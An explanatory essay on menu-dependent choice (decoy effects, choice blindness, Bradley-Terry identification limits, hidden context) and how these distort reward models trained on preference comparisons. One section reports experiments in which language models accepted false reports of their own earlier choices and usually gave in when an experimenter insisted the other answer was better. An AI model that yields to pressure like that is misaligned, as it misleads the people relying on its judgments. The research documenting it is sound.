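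The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. One worker had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. It differs from a menu effect because the two answers stayed the same and only the report of the person's choice changed.

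The 91% doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong. The workers made each choice with both answers in front of them, and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored it before any swap could happen. Of the 200 explanations Wu examined, 69 fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen, even though the worker hadn't objected to the swap. Another 42 fitted the substitute, and 71 were too vague to match to either. So some workers may have kept their original preference and not noticed, or not mentioned, that the text was different. The page also showed only one answer, without the letter A or B, whereas professional platforms often keep both on the screen.

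A better test of whether the labels are stable would be to have people judge the same pair again a week later, which Wu leaves for future work. Some indirect evidence is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This suggests that many of the pairs were close, although the disagreement is between different people, who may have had different tastes. A small change in the setting is most likely to change the result when a pair is close.

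Errors on close pairs also seem to do more harm. Wu trained two fairly small reward models on Anthropic's comparison data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 30% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 4.5 points, but reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score left almost no signal in either model. This was an extreme test, because real annotators would label many of those close pairs correctly. Still, an average effect of a few points could matter more than its size suggests if it falls mainly on close pairs.

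### Do language models show the same effects?

Developers also use language models as judges, and people have begun to let them shop on their behalf. If these models respond to decoys, a seller could influence their choices by adding a product that no sensible buyer would want.

Early tests found that irrelevant options swayed some AI models' choices. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the beer experiment's design for language models, and argues that models trained to follow instructions show cognitive biases. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose among job candidates. An inferior candidate could raise the chances of the one it resembled, which is called an attraction effect. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, favouring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications, while GPT-3.5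 showed weaker signs. But the results depended on the setup, and a first experiment in which GPT-4 hired a mechanical engineer found no attraction effect.

Peng and colleagues tested the same thing with digital twins, which are language models built to predict a particular person's answers. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. Unlike the 501 people, the twins showed no attraction effect.

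The twins may still be susceptible to decoys. They chose the target far more often than the people did on every kind of menu, which left little room for a decoy to raise the target's share. They were also only modestly good at predicting the people's choices, getting 58% of the choices between two options right, compared with 50% by chance.

Peng and colleagues report a negative compromise effect in the twins, meaning that they chose the middle option less often once the extreme one was available. But even under IIA, existing options lose share when some people choose a new one, so the twins' choices may be consistent with IIA. For the same reason, people's odds of choosing the middle option over the other original option may have changed even though the middle option's share didn't rise.

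Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among five ways LLM-based digital twins misrepresent people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found twins closer to the rational chooser of economic theory than to human decision-makers. If twins are also more rational than people when the menu changes, a developer who replaces annotators with twins would avoid some of the annotators' biases. But the twins might also miss cases where people have a good reason to care what else was on offer.

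Other features of the setting can change language models' choices a great deal even when the options stay the same. Wu had fifteen models choose between two responses, then calmly and falsely told each one that it had preferred the other. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some seemed to catch the mistake by relying on the reasons they had just written. When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false reports, up from 1.5%. Open pressure swayed the models far more often than misreporting did. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but insisted that the other response was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

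Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested how wording, rather than added options, affects the choices of twelve models acting as shoppers. Every question offered exactly two versions of a product, a standard one and a better, more expensive one. The researchers varied the sentences before the question. Some suggested buying for pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others suggested a routine purchase.

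The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the more expensive product after a cue about pleasure as after a cue about practicality. Describing the purchase as a treat rather than as ordinary more than tripled how often models chose the more expensive product, and paying with a gift card rather than a current account raised it by 36%. Earlier examples in the same prompt also affected choices. Models chose the more expensive option 49% of the time when eight preceding questions about other products all had practical cues, and 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure cues.

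Earlier consumer research found that people respond to such cues in the same direction, though Sun and colleagues didn't ask people their own questions. According to the theory they tested, a cue about pleasure makes people care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Larger models weren't reliably less swayed by the cues, and letting models reason at length before answering didn't reduce the effect on their choices.

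Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A person who asks for help buying a treat probably does want the nicer jam, and a good assistant would take that into account. But one cue was the kind of web page where the shopper found the product, either a curated page with staff picks or a marketplace sorted by price. The seller usually designs that page, so it may reveal little about what the buyer wants.

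## What can pairwise comparisons show about menu-dependent values?

Even with unlimited pairwise comparisons from one person whose tastes never changed, a developer might not be able to tell how he would choose from a larger menu. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether any amount of a given kind of data could determine the value of a quantity in a model. More comparisons average out noise, but they can't distinguish between two people who would answer every pairwise question alike and still choose differently from a menu of three.

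### What one pair reveals

We can split an option's value into a part that it has on every menu and parts that depend on what else is there. The value of x in menu S is then

v(x) + the sum of c(x, z) over every other option z in S

Here v(x) is the base value of x, and c(x, z) is how much the presence of z adds to or subtracts from that value. If a decoy makes the cheap beer more attractive, c(cheap beer, decoy) is positive. The person chooses by the logit rule, using these menu-dependent values instead of fixed scores. If every c is zero, this is the ordinary logit rule and IIA holds. A nonzero c describes a menu effect, whatever its cause.

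*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) analyses this model. It adds up the effects of the other options one at a time, so it is only an approximation on large menus. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, represents the compromise effect with an extra term for the joint effect of two extreme options. But when there are only three options in all, the simpler model can reproduce any choice probabilities above zero.

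If the person chooses between x and y alone, the logarithm of the odds of x over y is

v(x) − v(y) + c(x, y) − c(y, x)

We can infer this total from the data, but not its parts. A person might pick x because it is better, because y makes x look good, or because x makes y look bad.

Adding a third option z changes the log odds of x over y by c(x, z) − c(y, z). This difference is the menu effect we want to measure, but it doesn't appear in the log odds for any pair. The log odds of x over z include c(x, z), but always with c(z, x) subtracted, and no combination of pairwise results separates the two terms.

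### Two customers with the same pairwise choices

Two customers order from a restaurant that serves pizza (A), chicken curry (B) and lamb curry (C). For both, v(A) = ln 2 and v(B) = v(C) = 0. The first pays no attention to the rest of the menu, so all his context terms are zero. The second thinks a restaurant that serves two curries probably makes good curry. Each curry therefore gains value when the other is on the menu, so c(B, C) = c(C, B) = ln 4.

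When either customer chooses between the pizza and one curry, the other curry is absent, and the odds are 2:1 for the pizza. When the second customer chooses between the two curries, both curries gain ln 4. The equal gains cancel, so she chooses each curry half the time, as the first customer does. On the full menu, the pizza and the two curries have weights of 2, 1 and 1 for the first customer and 2, 4 and 4 for the second, because gaining ln 4 multiplies a curry's weight by exp(ln 4), which is 4.

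| Menu | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, chicken curry | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Pizza, lamb curry | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Chicken curry, lamb curry | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Pizza, chicken curry, lamb curry | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 |

A Bradley-Terry model fits both customers' pairwise choices perfectly, with the same scores for each. It correctly predicts what the first customer orders from the full menu. For the second, it predicts that she will order pizza half the time, but she orders a curry four times in five. The developer could not detect this error from her pairwise data, since the model fits them perfectly.

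Pairwise choices don't limit the size of the error either. If we replace ln 4 with ln 100, every pairwise choice stays the same and the pizza's share of the full menu falls to 1%. If each curry instead makes the other less attractive by ln 100, the pizza's share rises to 99%.

### The last apple in pairwise data

The guest who won't take the last apple is a version of the second customer. Sen specifies her choices from two menus, and her choices from the other pairs are easy to infer. She also takes nothing if only the second apple is on offer, and if she must take one of the two apples, she doesn't mind which.

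Her pairwise data form a consistent ranking, with "nothing" at the top and the two apples tied below it. Anyone fitting scores to them would conclude that she doesn't like apples. "Nothing" would also have the highest score with twenty apples in the basket, so an agent that picked the highest-scoring option for her would never bring her one. If her choices are noisy and she declines a lone apple nine times in ten, the logit rule predicts that she will decline 9/11 of the time (82%) when there are two, but in fact she would take one.

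*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) sets aside forbidden options before inferring what someone prefers. On this approach, declining the lone apple shows that the guest obeys the norm against taking the last one, but not whether she likes apples. Her other pairwise choices don't reveal this either, because every choice between an apple and nothing involves a last apple. A developer who knows the norm can avoid wrongly concluding that she prefers nothing to an apple, but still has to offer her a basket with more than one apple to learn whether she likes them.

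### When pairs are enough

Some people's pairwise choices determine their choices from larger menus. This requires a condition called binariness, which says that a person would choose an option from a menu exactly when she would choose it from a pair with each of the other options on that menu. If it holds, we can work out her choice from a menu of fifty options by looking up her choices from the pairs.

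Binariness is equivalent to contraction consistency and the expansion condition together. Contraction consistency implies that an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from every pair in that menu that contains it. Expansion implies that an option chosen from all of those pairs is also chosen from the large menu. The apple guest, who violates contraction consistency, also violates expansion, because she chooses to take nothing from each of two pairs but takes something from the menu that combines them.

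Choices can satisfy binariness even when no fixed scores reproduce them, as most people's verdicts in Horton's rescue case do. Noisy choices require a stronger condition, and IIA is sufficient because, if it holds, the pairwise odds determine the choice probabilities on every menu.

All of these conditions concern how choices from small menus relate to choices from large ones, so someone who has seen only pairs can't check any of them directly. She can assume that they hold, which may be reasonable for many people and many menus, but the pairwise data would look just as good if that assumption were false.

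### Which menus would settle it?

Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size cannot identify the context terms, so collecting only pairs or only triples is not enough. In their example, someone chooses a, b and c from a menu of three with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If IIA holds, the odds of a over b must also be 8:1 when only those two are offered. Without IIA, the same choices from the triple are compatible with any pairwise odds.

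They also give a sufficient condition. The data identify the model if they include choices from every menu of each of two different sizes, at least one of which is neither two nor the total number of options. With four dishes, choices from all the pairs and all the triples would be enough.

We can see the reason for the proviso by counting. For n options the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free quantities, which is 11 for four dishes. The six pairs give six numbers and the full menu of four gives three more, so two quantities remain undetermined. If we combine the pairs with the four triples instead of the full menu, we get eight more numbers, for a total of 14, which is more than enough. The condition isn't necessary, however. With three dishes, no menu size meets the proviso, but the pairs and the full menu give five numbers for five quantities, which is how we can tell the two customers apart.

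If we drop the assumption that context effects add up one option at a time, we need choices from every menu. With ten options, the number of free quantities rises from 89 to 4,097.

Even then, choices don't settle how to divide value between v and c. If the presence of lamb curry makes every other dish more attractive by the same amount, the effect on choices is the same as if lamb curry were less attractive by that amount. Seshadri and colleagues pick one description by convention, requiring each option's effects on the others to sum to zero. Under that convention, the second customer's base values put the pizza ahead of each curry by ln 4 rather than ln 2, and adding a second curry makes the pizza less attractive as well as making the first curry more attractive. Both descriptions predict the same orders from every menu, so her choices can't show how much she values the pizza "in itself".

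A model can be fitted even when the data don't determine its parameters. Seshadri and colleagues fitted their model to a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. Because every menu had three photographs, many different sets of context terms fitted equally well. They added a penalty for large values, so the fitting procedure chose the smallest set. The model then predicted choices from new triples better than fixed scores could, but this doesn't show that it would predict choices from menus of two or ten, where the other sets of context terms would make different predictions.

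Data with varied menus can reveal more. Surveys around San Francisco recorded over 8,000 choices of how to travel to work and to the shops, and different travellers had different options. From these data, Seshadri and colleagues rejected IIA with a p-value of about one in ten million. The surveys pool many travellers, though, and the similarity effect could produce this result without the menu changing anyone's values.

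### What cycles do and do not prove

A cycle in someone's reliable pairwise choices proves that there is a menu effect, even if she has never been offered more than two options at once. Whichever option she would take from a menu of all the options in the cycle, one of the others beats it in a pair, so her choices must violate contraction consistency.

When choices are noisy, we can apply a finer test. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that fixed scores can reproduce a set of pairwise odds if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. For example, if the odds of A over B are 2:1 and those of B over C are 3:1, the odds of A over C must be 6:1. Odds of 4:1 would fail the test, even though A would still be favoured over B, and both over C.

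But a cycle doesn't show what caused it. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, describe a driver with three routes to work, which we can call the bridge, the coast road and the high street. She first rules out any route that clearly has more traffic than another, then takes the shortest of those left. The high street is the shortest and the coast road the longest. The coast road clearly has less traffic than the high street, but she can't tell how the other pairs compare on traffic.

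She therefore chooses the bridge rather than the coast road because it is shorter, the coast road rather than the high street because it is quieter, and the high street rather than the bridge because it is shorter. These choices form a cycle. With all three routes open, she rules out the high street because the coast road is quieter, then takes the bridge because it is shorter than the coast road. This is a menu effect without a menu-dependent value, because no route becomes longer or busier because of what else is open, and she always cares about the same two things in the same order.

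Cyclical choices can come from regret in someone whose values really do depend on the rejected option, from pooling the choices of several people who each have fixed scores, or from carelessness. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment by Loomes and colleagues in which 14% to 29% of choices were cyclical and 64% of the participants produced at least one cycle. These figures are less striking than they sound, because somebody who answered three pairwise questions by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

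The absence of cycles is even weaker evidence. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if no single ranking can explain someone's choices, then either her pairwise choices contain a cycle, or some option beats every other option on a menu in pairs but she doesn't choose it from that menu, or both. Pairwise data can reveal only cycles. The apple guest fits the second pattern, and so does the diner if he would take either salmon or steak over frog legs. Decoys needn't create a cycle either, since a decoy can lose to both of the other beers and still change the choice between them.

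Manzini and Mariotti also show that someone like the driver, who applies fixed criteria in a fixed order, can never produce the second pattern, however many criteria she uses, because an option that beats each rival in a pair will survive every round of elimination. So a developer who searched pairwise data for cycles to find menu-dependent values would wrongly flag the driver and miss the apple guest.

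The decomposition shows why the finer test misses such people as well. Around a cycle the base values cancel, and the log odds sum to

c(A, B) − c(B, A) + c(B, C) − c(C, B) + c(C, A) − c(A, C)

A nonzero sum means that at least one context term is nonzero. But effects that are equal in both directions cancel out, as they do for the second customer's two curries.

### When people don't notice the difference

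Xing's own explanation for cycles is that people pay more attention to some differences than to others. An annotator can see at once that an answer is incoherent, but may need ten minutes to find the mistake in a fluent one. Xing writes the log odds of choosing one response over another as

default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in value that the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or above, that can vary between comparisons. The default covers anything that sways the choice without depending on the true gap, such as the order of the responses or a liking for a familiar format. The formula is loosely based on an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of learning something against the effort it takes.

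Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 60% of the time, which is a log odds of about 0.4. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | True gap | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A is worse, but has a more appealing format | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A Bradley-Terry model always adopts the first explanation. The second is more worrying, because A might be the response without the dangerous mistake.

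Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any set of true values and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. If we assume there are no defaults, the majority in each comparison chooses the better response, but we still don't learn how much better it is.

A fitted ranking can be wrong when some pairs are easier to compare than others. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first because B wins more comparisons than A.

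If everyone paid the same attention to every comparison and had no defaults, the log odds would be a rescaled version of the true gaps and would pass the cycle test. When attention is uneven, the log odds will usually fail the test. Xing looked for such failures in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. The data had 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. After dropping ties and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

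Fixed scores could not account for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Some of this is chance, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, in which every option has a fixed score. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

This is decent evidence that no single score per language model explains the votes, but the departure is small and depends somewhat on how the votes are analyzed. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.06, and when sparsely compared pairs were included, the result was no longer significant. Xing also notes that the votes combine many users and prompts, which could create cycles even without uneven attention. For example, one model might beat another mainly because users asked that pair about code. Reward models score responses, not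 whole language models, so the test doesn't directly measure how badly reward models fit.

The small departure doesn't rule out menu effects. Every vote was a choice between two answers, so a population of people like the second customer would have passed the test.

Xing suggests recording how people decide as well as what they choose. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap in closeness was largest. Response time carried a little information about the size of the gap, and a single choice carried almost none. How strongly choices tracked the gap varied sixfold between people, so pooling annotators could itself produce uneven attention across pairs.

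Judging essays is very different from judging angles, and an annotator who misses a subtle mistake may decide as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference. But annotation platforms usually record response times already, so it would be easy to test whether they help separate close pairs from difficult ones. Response times would help less with the two customers, who could take the same time as each other on every pair and still order differently once both curries are on the menu.

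## What does a standard reward model learn when choices depend on the menu?

A Bradley-Terry model fits the second customer's pairwise choices perfectly and makes wrong predictions only when all three dishes are on the menu. No set of fixed scores fits the pairwise choices of some other people, such as the woman who feels regret. Training still produces scores for them, because it returns the best-fitting scores even when the fit is bad.

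### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If a developer collects 100 comparisons of each pair, every option wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. The best-fitting standard reward model gives all three the same score, so it predicts that each option in a pair will be chosen 50% of the time.

Now suppose she collects 300 comparisons of A with B and still only 100 of each other pair. A wins 260 of its 400 comparisons (65%), C wins 100 of 200 (50%) and B wins 140 of 400 (35%). The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. C wins exactly half the time, so its score must lie midway between the other two. If g is the gap between A and C, and also between C and B, A's predicted wins come to 260 when

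300 / (1 + exp(−2g)) + 100 / (1 + exp(−g)) = 260

which gives a g of about 0.36. By the same reasoning, the developer can put any of the three options first:

| Pair with three times as many comparisons | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|
| None | All equal |
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |

The annotators have the same preferences in every row, so the ranking reflects only which pair the developer chose to compare most.

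The fitted ranking isn't a good summary of the majority's choices either. With the extra A-B comparisons, the scores predict that A beats C 59% of the time and that C beats B 59% of the time, but most annotators prefer C to A and B to C. The fitted ranking (A, C, B) agrees with the majority on only one pair, whereas the ranking A, B, C would agree on two.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the actual and predicted probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores matches every probability, the weights make no difference once there are enough data. Otherwise, training favours accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones.

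Fixed scores can match only a limited range of pairwise choice probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 free differences between scores. Ten responses to a prompt therefore have 45 probabilities but only 9 free differences.

An 80% cycle is an extreme case. In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, fixed scores accounted for all but 4.2% of the variation. If each of the three preferences in the cycle held 55% of the time instead of 80%, the gaps would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.06. But a developer who uses best-of-N sampling keeps the top response no matter how small its lead is.

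A good fit is only weak evidence that the model describes people's preferences, though. Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley-Terry model can represent any dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. Developers can build such data by taking every chosen response from a good generator and every rejected one from a bad generator. The model would then fit because of how they built the dataset, whatever people's preferences are.

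### Three long answers and a short one

Larger menus can distort what a reward model learns even when nobody's preferences are cyclical. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) seems to be the first full account of how assuming IIA distorts reward learning.

One experiment used two OpenAI models' answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short "no", while GPT-4 added some information about him. One training set had 800 menus with one answer from each model, and another had 800 menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also replaced human annotators, prompted to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer from about 70% of the menus in both sets.

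The reward model trained on pairs almost always gave the GPT-4 answer a higher score. The one trained on menus of four tended to favour the GPT-3.5 answer, and on new pairs it predicted the annotators' choices less accurately than a coin toss.

Suppose 40% of annotators like short answers and 60% like long ones, and a menu has one short answer and three equally good long ones. The short answer gets 40% of the choices and each long answer gets 20%. Under the logit rule, the odds between two options are the ratio of their shares, so the fitted odds are 2:1 in favour of the short answer. The reward model then predicts that the short answer will beat a single long one 67% of the time, but only 40% of annotators would choose it in that comparison.

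The IIA assumption causes the error. Suppose 40% of people choose the short answer over one long answer. Under IIA, adding two more equally appealing long answers would cut the short answer's share to 2/11, or 18%. Its actual share stays at 40%, because the new answers take choices only from the first long one. A model that assumes IIA can account for this only by giving the short answer a higher score.

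This is Tversky's similarity effect, as with the salmon and the trout. It requires near-duplicate answers and annotators who want different things. But the annotators' values in the example don't depend on the menu, because each annotator prefers the same kind of answer on every menu.

Xu and colleagues also work out when the error occurs. In their simplified setting, there are two kinds of answer, each annotator likes one kind, and the language model being trained writes the menus. The reward model favours a kind of answer only if annotators choose it more often than its average share of the menus that contain both kinds. If the language model writes that kind with probability q and each menu has n answers, the average share is

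(q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

The reward model favours a kind of answer only if the share of annotators who like it is above a threshold. For pairs the threshold is always one half, so the reward model favours what the majority likes. With menus of four, if 80% of the language model's answers are of that kind (q = 80%), the threshold is 66%. If 60% of annotators like that kind of answer, the reward model will therefore favour the other kind. As a result, training is more likely to push a language model in the wrong direction if it already writes mostly what people want.

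Menus of this size occur in practice. Some customer service software suggests several replies, and the developer can train on which one the employee sends. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might help, but whether it does depends on what people report. Suppose 100 annotators see a menu with one short answer and three long ones, and 40 like the short one best and the other 60 like it least. If each annotator picks only a favourite, and the developer records it as beating the other three, the short answer wins 120 comparisons with long answers and loses 60. The odds are 2:1 again. If everyone ranks all four, as InstructGPT's annotators did, the short answer wins 120 and loses 180, which gives the correct odds of 2:3.

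Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, makes the same error on larger menus. Two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning scores each answer by the language model's probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two kinds of answer, and there are 10 ways to write the first kind and m ways to write the second. The fit makes each answer of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each of the second, so the first kind's total probability is 15/(15 + m). This is 60% when m is 10, as intended, but 13% when m is 100. Since there are usually more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers.

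### One score for many people

Training on pairs avoids the error with the short answer, but it is still hard for one score to represent people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator is, which instructions she followed or how tired she was.

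In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 20% of customers gain 10 units of value from the information and 80% lose 1 unit from having to read it. Including it gives customers an average gain of 1.2 units, but they reject it in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

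Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data contain every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats each of the others. This matches the ranking by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. The two rankings can differ when some people care much more than others, as with the grants. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons, however many there are. Ranking by average value isn't always desirable, though, because it gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences.

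The five friends choosing a dish were using a Borda count, which is how steak could win although three of them preferred salmon. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the same pattern of preferences with colours instead of dishes. They generated 2,048 comparisons from five imaginary voters and used RLHF to train a small language model to name a colour. The model almost always named the colour that corresponded to steak. When they left the third colour out of the data, it named the majority's favourite instead. They had turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so ordinary training would probably give a less extreme result.

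Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, while Xu and colleagues criticize RLHF for assuming it. Both are right because they are referring to different conditions with the same name. A Bradley-Terry model satisfies Luce's condition but violates Arrow's when it combines people's preferences.

Near-duplicates can also change a ranking learned from pairs. Suppose the data include four almost identical steaks, along with the salmon and the frog legs, and the friends choose between steaks at random. Each steak wins 14.5 of its 25 comparisons on average and the salmon wins 15 of 25, so the salmon moves ahead. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a response very similar to an existing one should barely change the learned scores. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the standard method fails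 this condition, but a version that weights responses to account for near-duplicates meets it if preferences change smoothly as the wording changes. Training on pairs is therefore safer than Xu's experiment with four answers, but near-duplicates can still affect the result.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat it in an average majority vote. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it, so the five friends would get salmon. For the 80% cycle, it picks A, B and C a third of the time each. The lottery uses the margin of victory in each pair, so comparing A and B three times as often doesn't change the probabilities. In a test with three voters whose preferences formed a cycle, a method that approximates maximal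 lotteries named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

That is a sensible way to treat voters who disagree, but a maximal lottery also depends only on pairwise comparisons, so it misses menu effects too. It would select pizza for both of the restaurant's customers, although the second usually wants a curry when she sees the full menu.

### When the learner assumes the wrong menu

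In the examples so far, the developer knows what each person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person considered. A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack next to it. If a robot assumes that she considered both, it will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

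More data doesn't always help. Suppose 80 out of 100 shoppers notice only the flashy pack and buy it, while the other 20 notice both packs and buy the plain one. The flashy pack outsells the plain one 4 to 1, even though everyone who compared the two preferred the plain one.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot that inferred from each route how much the person minded the lava. They varied the routes available to the person and the routes the robot assumed were available. A wrong assumption typically made no difference to how well the robot then performed. If the person would choose the same route from the real menu and the assumed one, and the robot assumes too small a menu as often as too large a one, its mistakes are as likely to help as to harm, and their effects cancel out on average.

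The worst results came when the two menus only partly overlapped and the best route was on the robot's menu but not the person's. The route she chose can then be the best on her menu but the worst on the one the robot assumed, in which case the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she walked through lava to get there. The robot assumed she had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and concluded she minded lava much less than she did.

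Not knowing the menu matters less for ordinary preference data, where an annotator compares two answers on a screen, than when developers learn from what people do, such as which of five suggested replies an employee sends. If she read only the first two replies, the other three weren't really on her menu.

### Telling the causes apart

Choices that don't fit fixed scores may come from pooling people who disagree, from bias or from menu-dependent values. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that can detect hidden context but not identify it. It gives each response a range of possible scores, then estimates how much of the variation in scores the response itself explains. They tried it on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the response explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness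 data, 77% in the harmlessness data and 53% in the two combined. A low figure shows that the inputs are missing something, but that could be a second kind of annotator or a bias that all the annotators share.

The size of a cycle can rule out pooling as its only cause. Pooling can create a cycle even if everybody is consistent, as Maura-Rivero's three voters show. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, so two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single ranking can agree with more than two of those three preferences, so however many consistent people we pool, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. The 80% cycle adds up to 240%, so pooling alone can't explain it, and neither can random noise in the choices of people with fixed scores.

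This argument assumes that the same mix of people judges every pair, which often isn't true. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that people who write their own prompts also decide which answers they compare. Doctors, for instance, ask more specialised questions than other users and may like more technical answers. A reward model could then wrongly predict that everyone prefers technical answers on those subjects. If different groups judge each pair, pooling their choices can produce a cycle of any strength. Developers can prevent this by assigning prompts at random, or reduce it by recording relevant facts about each user and adjusting for them. Adjustment only works if every kind of user had some chance of seeing every kind of comparison.

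Larger menus help here too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that this requires rankings of three or more responses. It is simpler to record who made each judgment and have the same person judge several menus. If her own choices show a menu effect beyond ordinary noise, pooling can't be the whole explanation, and the developer can test the others:

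| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't notice an option | Make sure that she reads every option | The effect disappears |
| The menu told her something | Tell her the same fact on every menu | The effect disappears |
| The comparison distorted her judgment | Show the same options in a different format | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Her values depend on the menu | Make all of these changes | The effect remains |

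For example, if the first diner already knows that the kitchen is good, he will order steak whether or not he hears about frog legs. In the gambling experiments by Frederick and colleagues, replacing percentages with wheels almost eliminated the decoy effect, which suggests that the percentages had distorted people's judgment. The guest would leave the last apple however we displayed the basket.

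The last row of the table is the weakest because it relies on ruling out the other explanations. Some distortions may survive every change of format a developer thinks of. For example, Chad prefers the new relationship whenever he compares it with his marriage, no matter how someone describes the two. His choices would look the same as those of a man who values novelty more when the alternative is familiar.

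## Can a reward model take the menu into account?

A reward model can give the same response different scores on different menus if it takes the whole menu as input. The additive model that distinguished the restaurant's two customers does this with a separate number for each dish's effect on each other dish. This works for a restaurant that serves the same dishes every night. But AI answers rarely recur, so learning how one answer about tax affects another wouldn't help a developer with the next question. She needs a model that learns how the options' features affect each other's appeal, for example that a short answer becomes more appealing when the others are very long.

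### Scores that depend on the menu

Zhang and colleagues built DeepHalo, a neural network that works from features such as a hotel's price and star rating. Each layer summarizes the whole menu and uses the summary to adjust how the network represents each option. After one layer, an option's score can reflect the separate effect of each other option. After two, it can also reflect the joint effect of two others, which the compromise effect requires. The developer therefore limits the complexity of the menu effects by choosing the number of layers. The final scores go into the logit rule.

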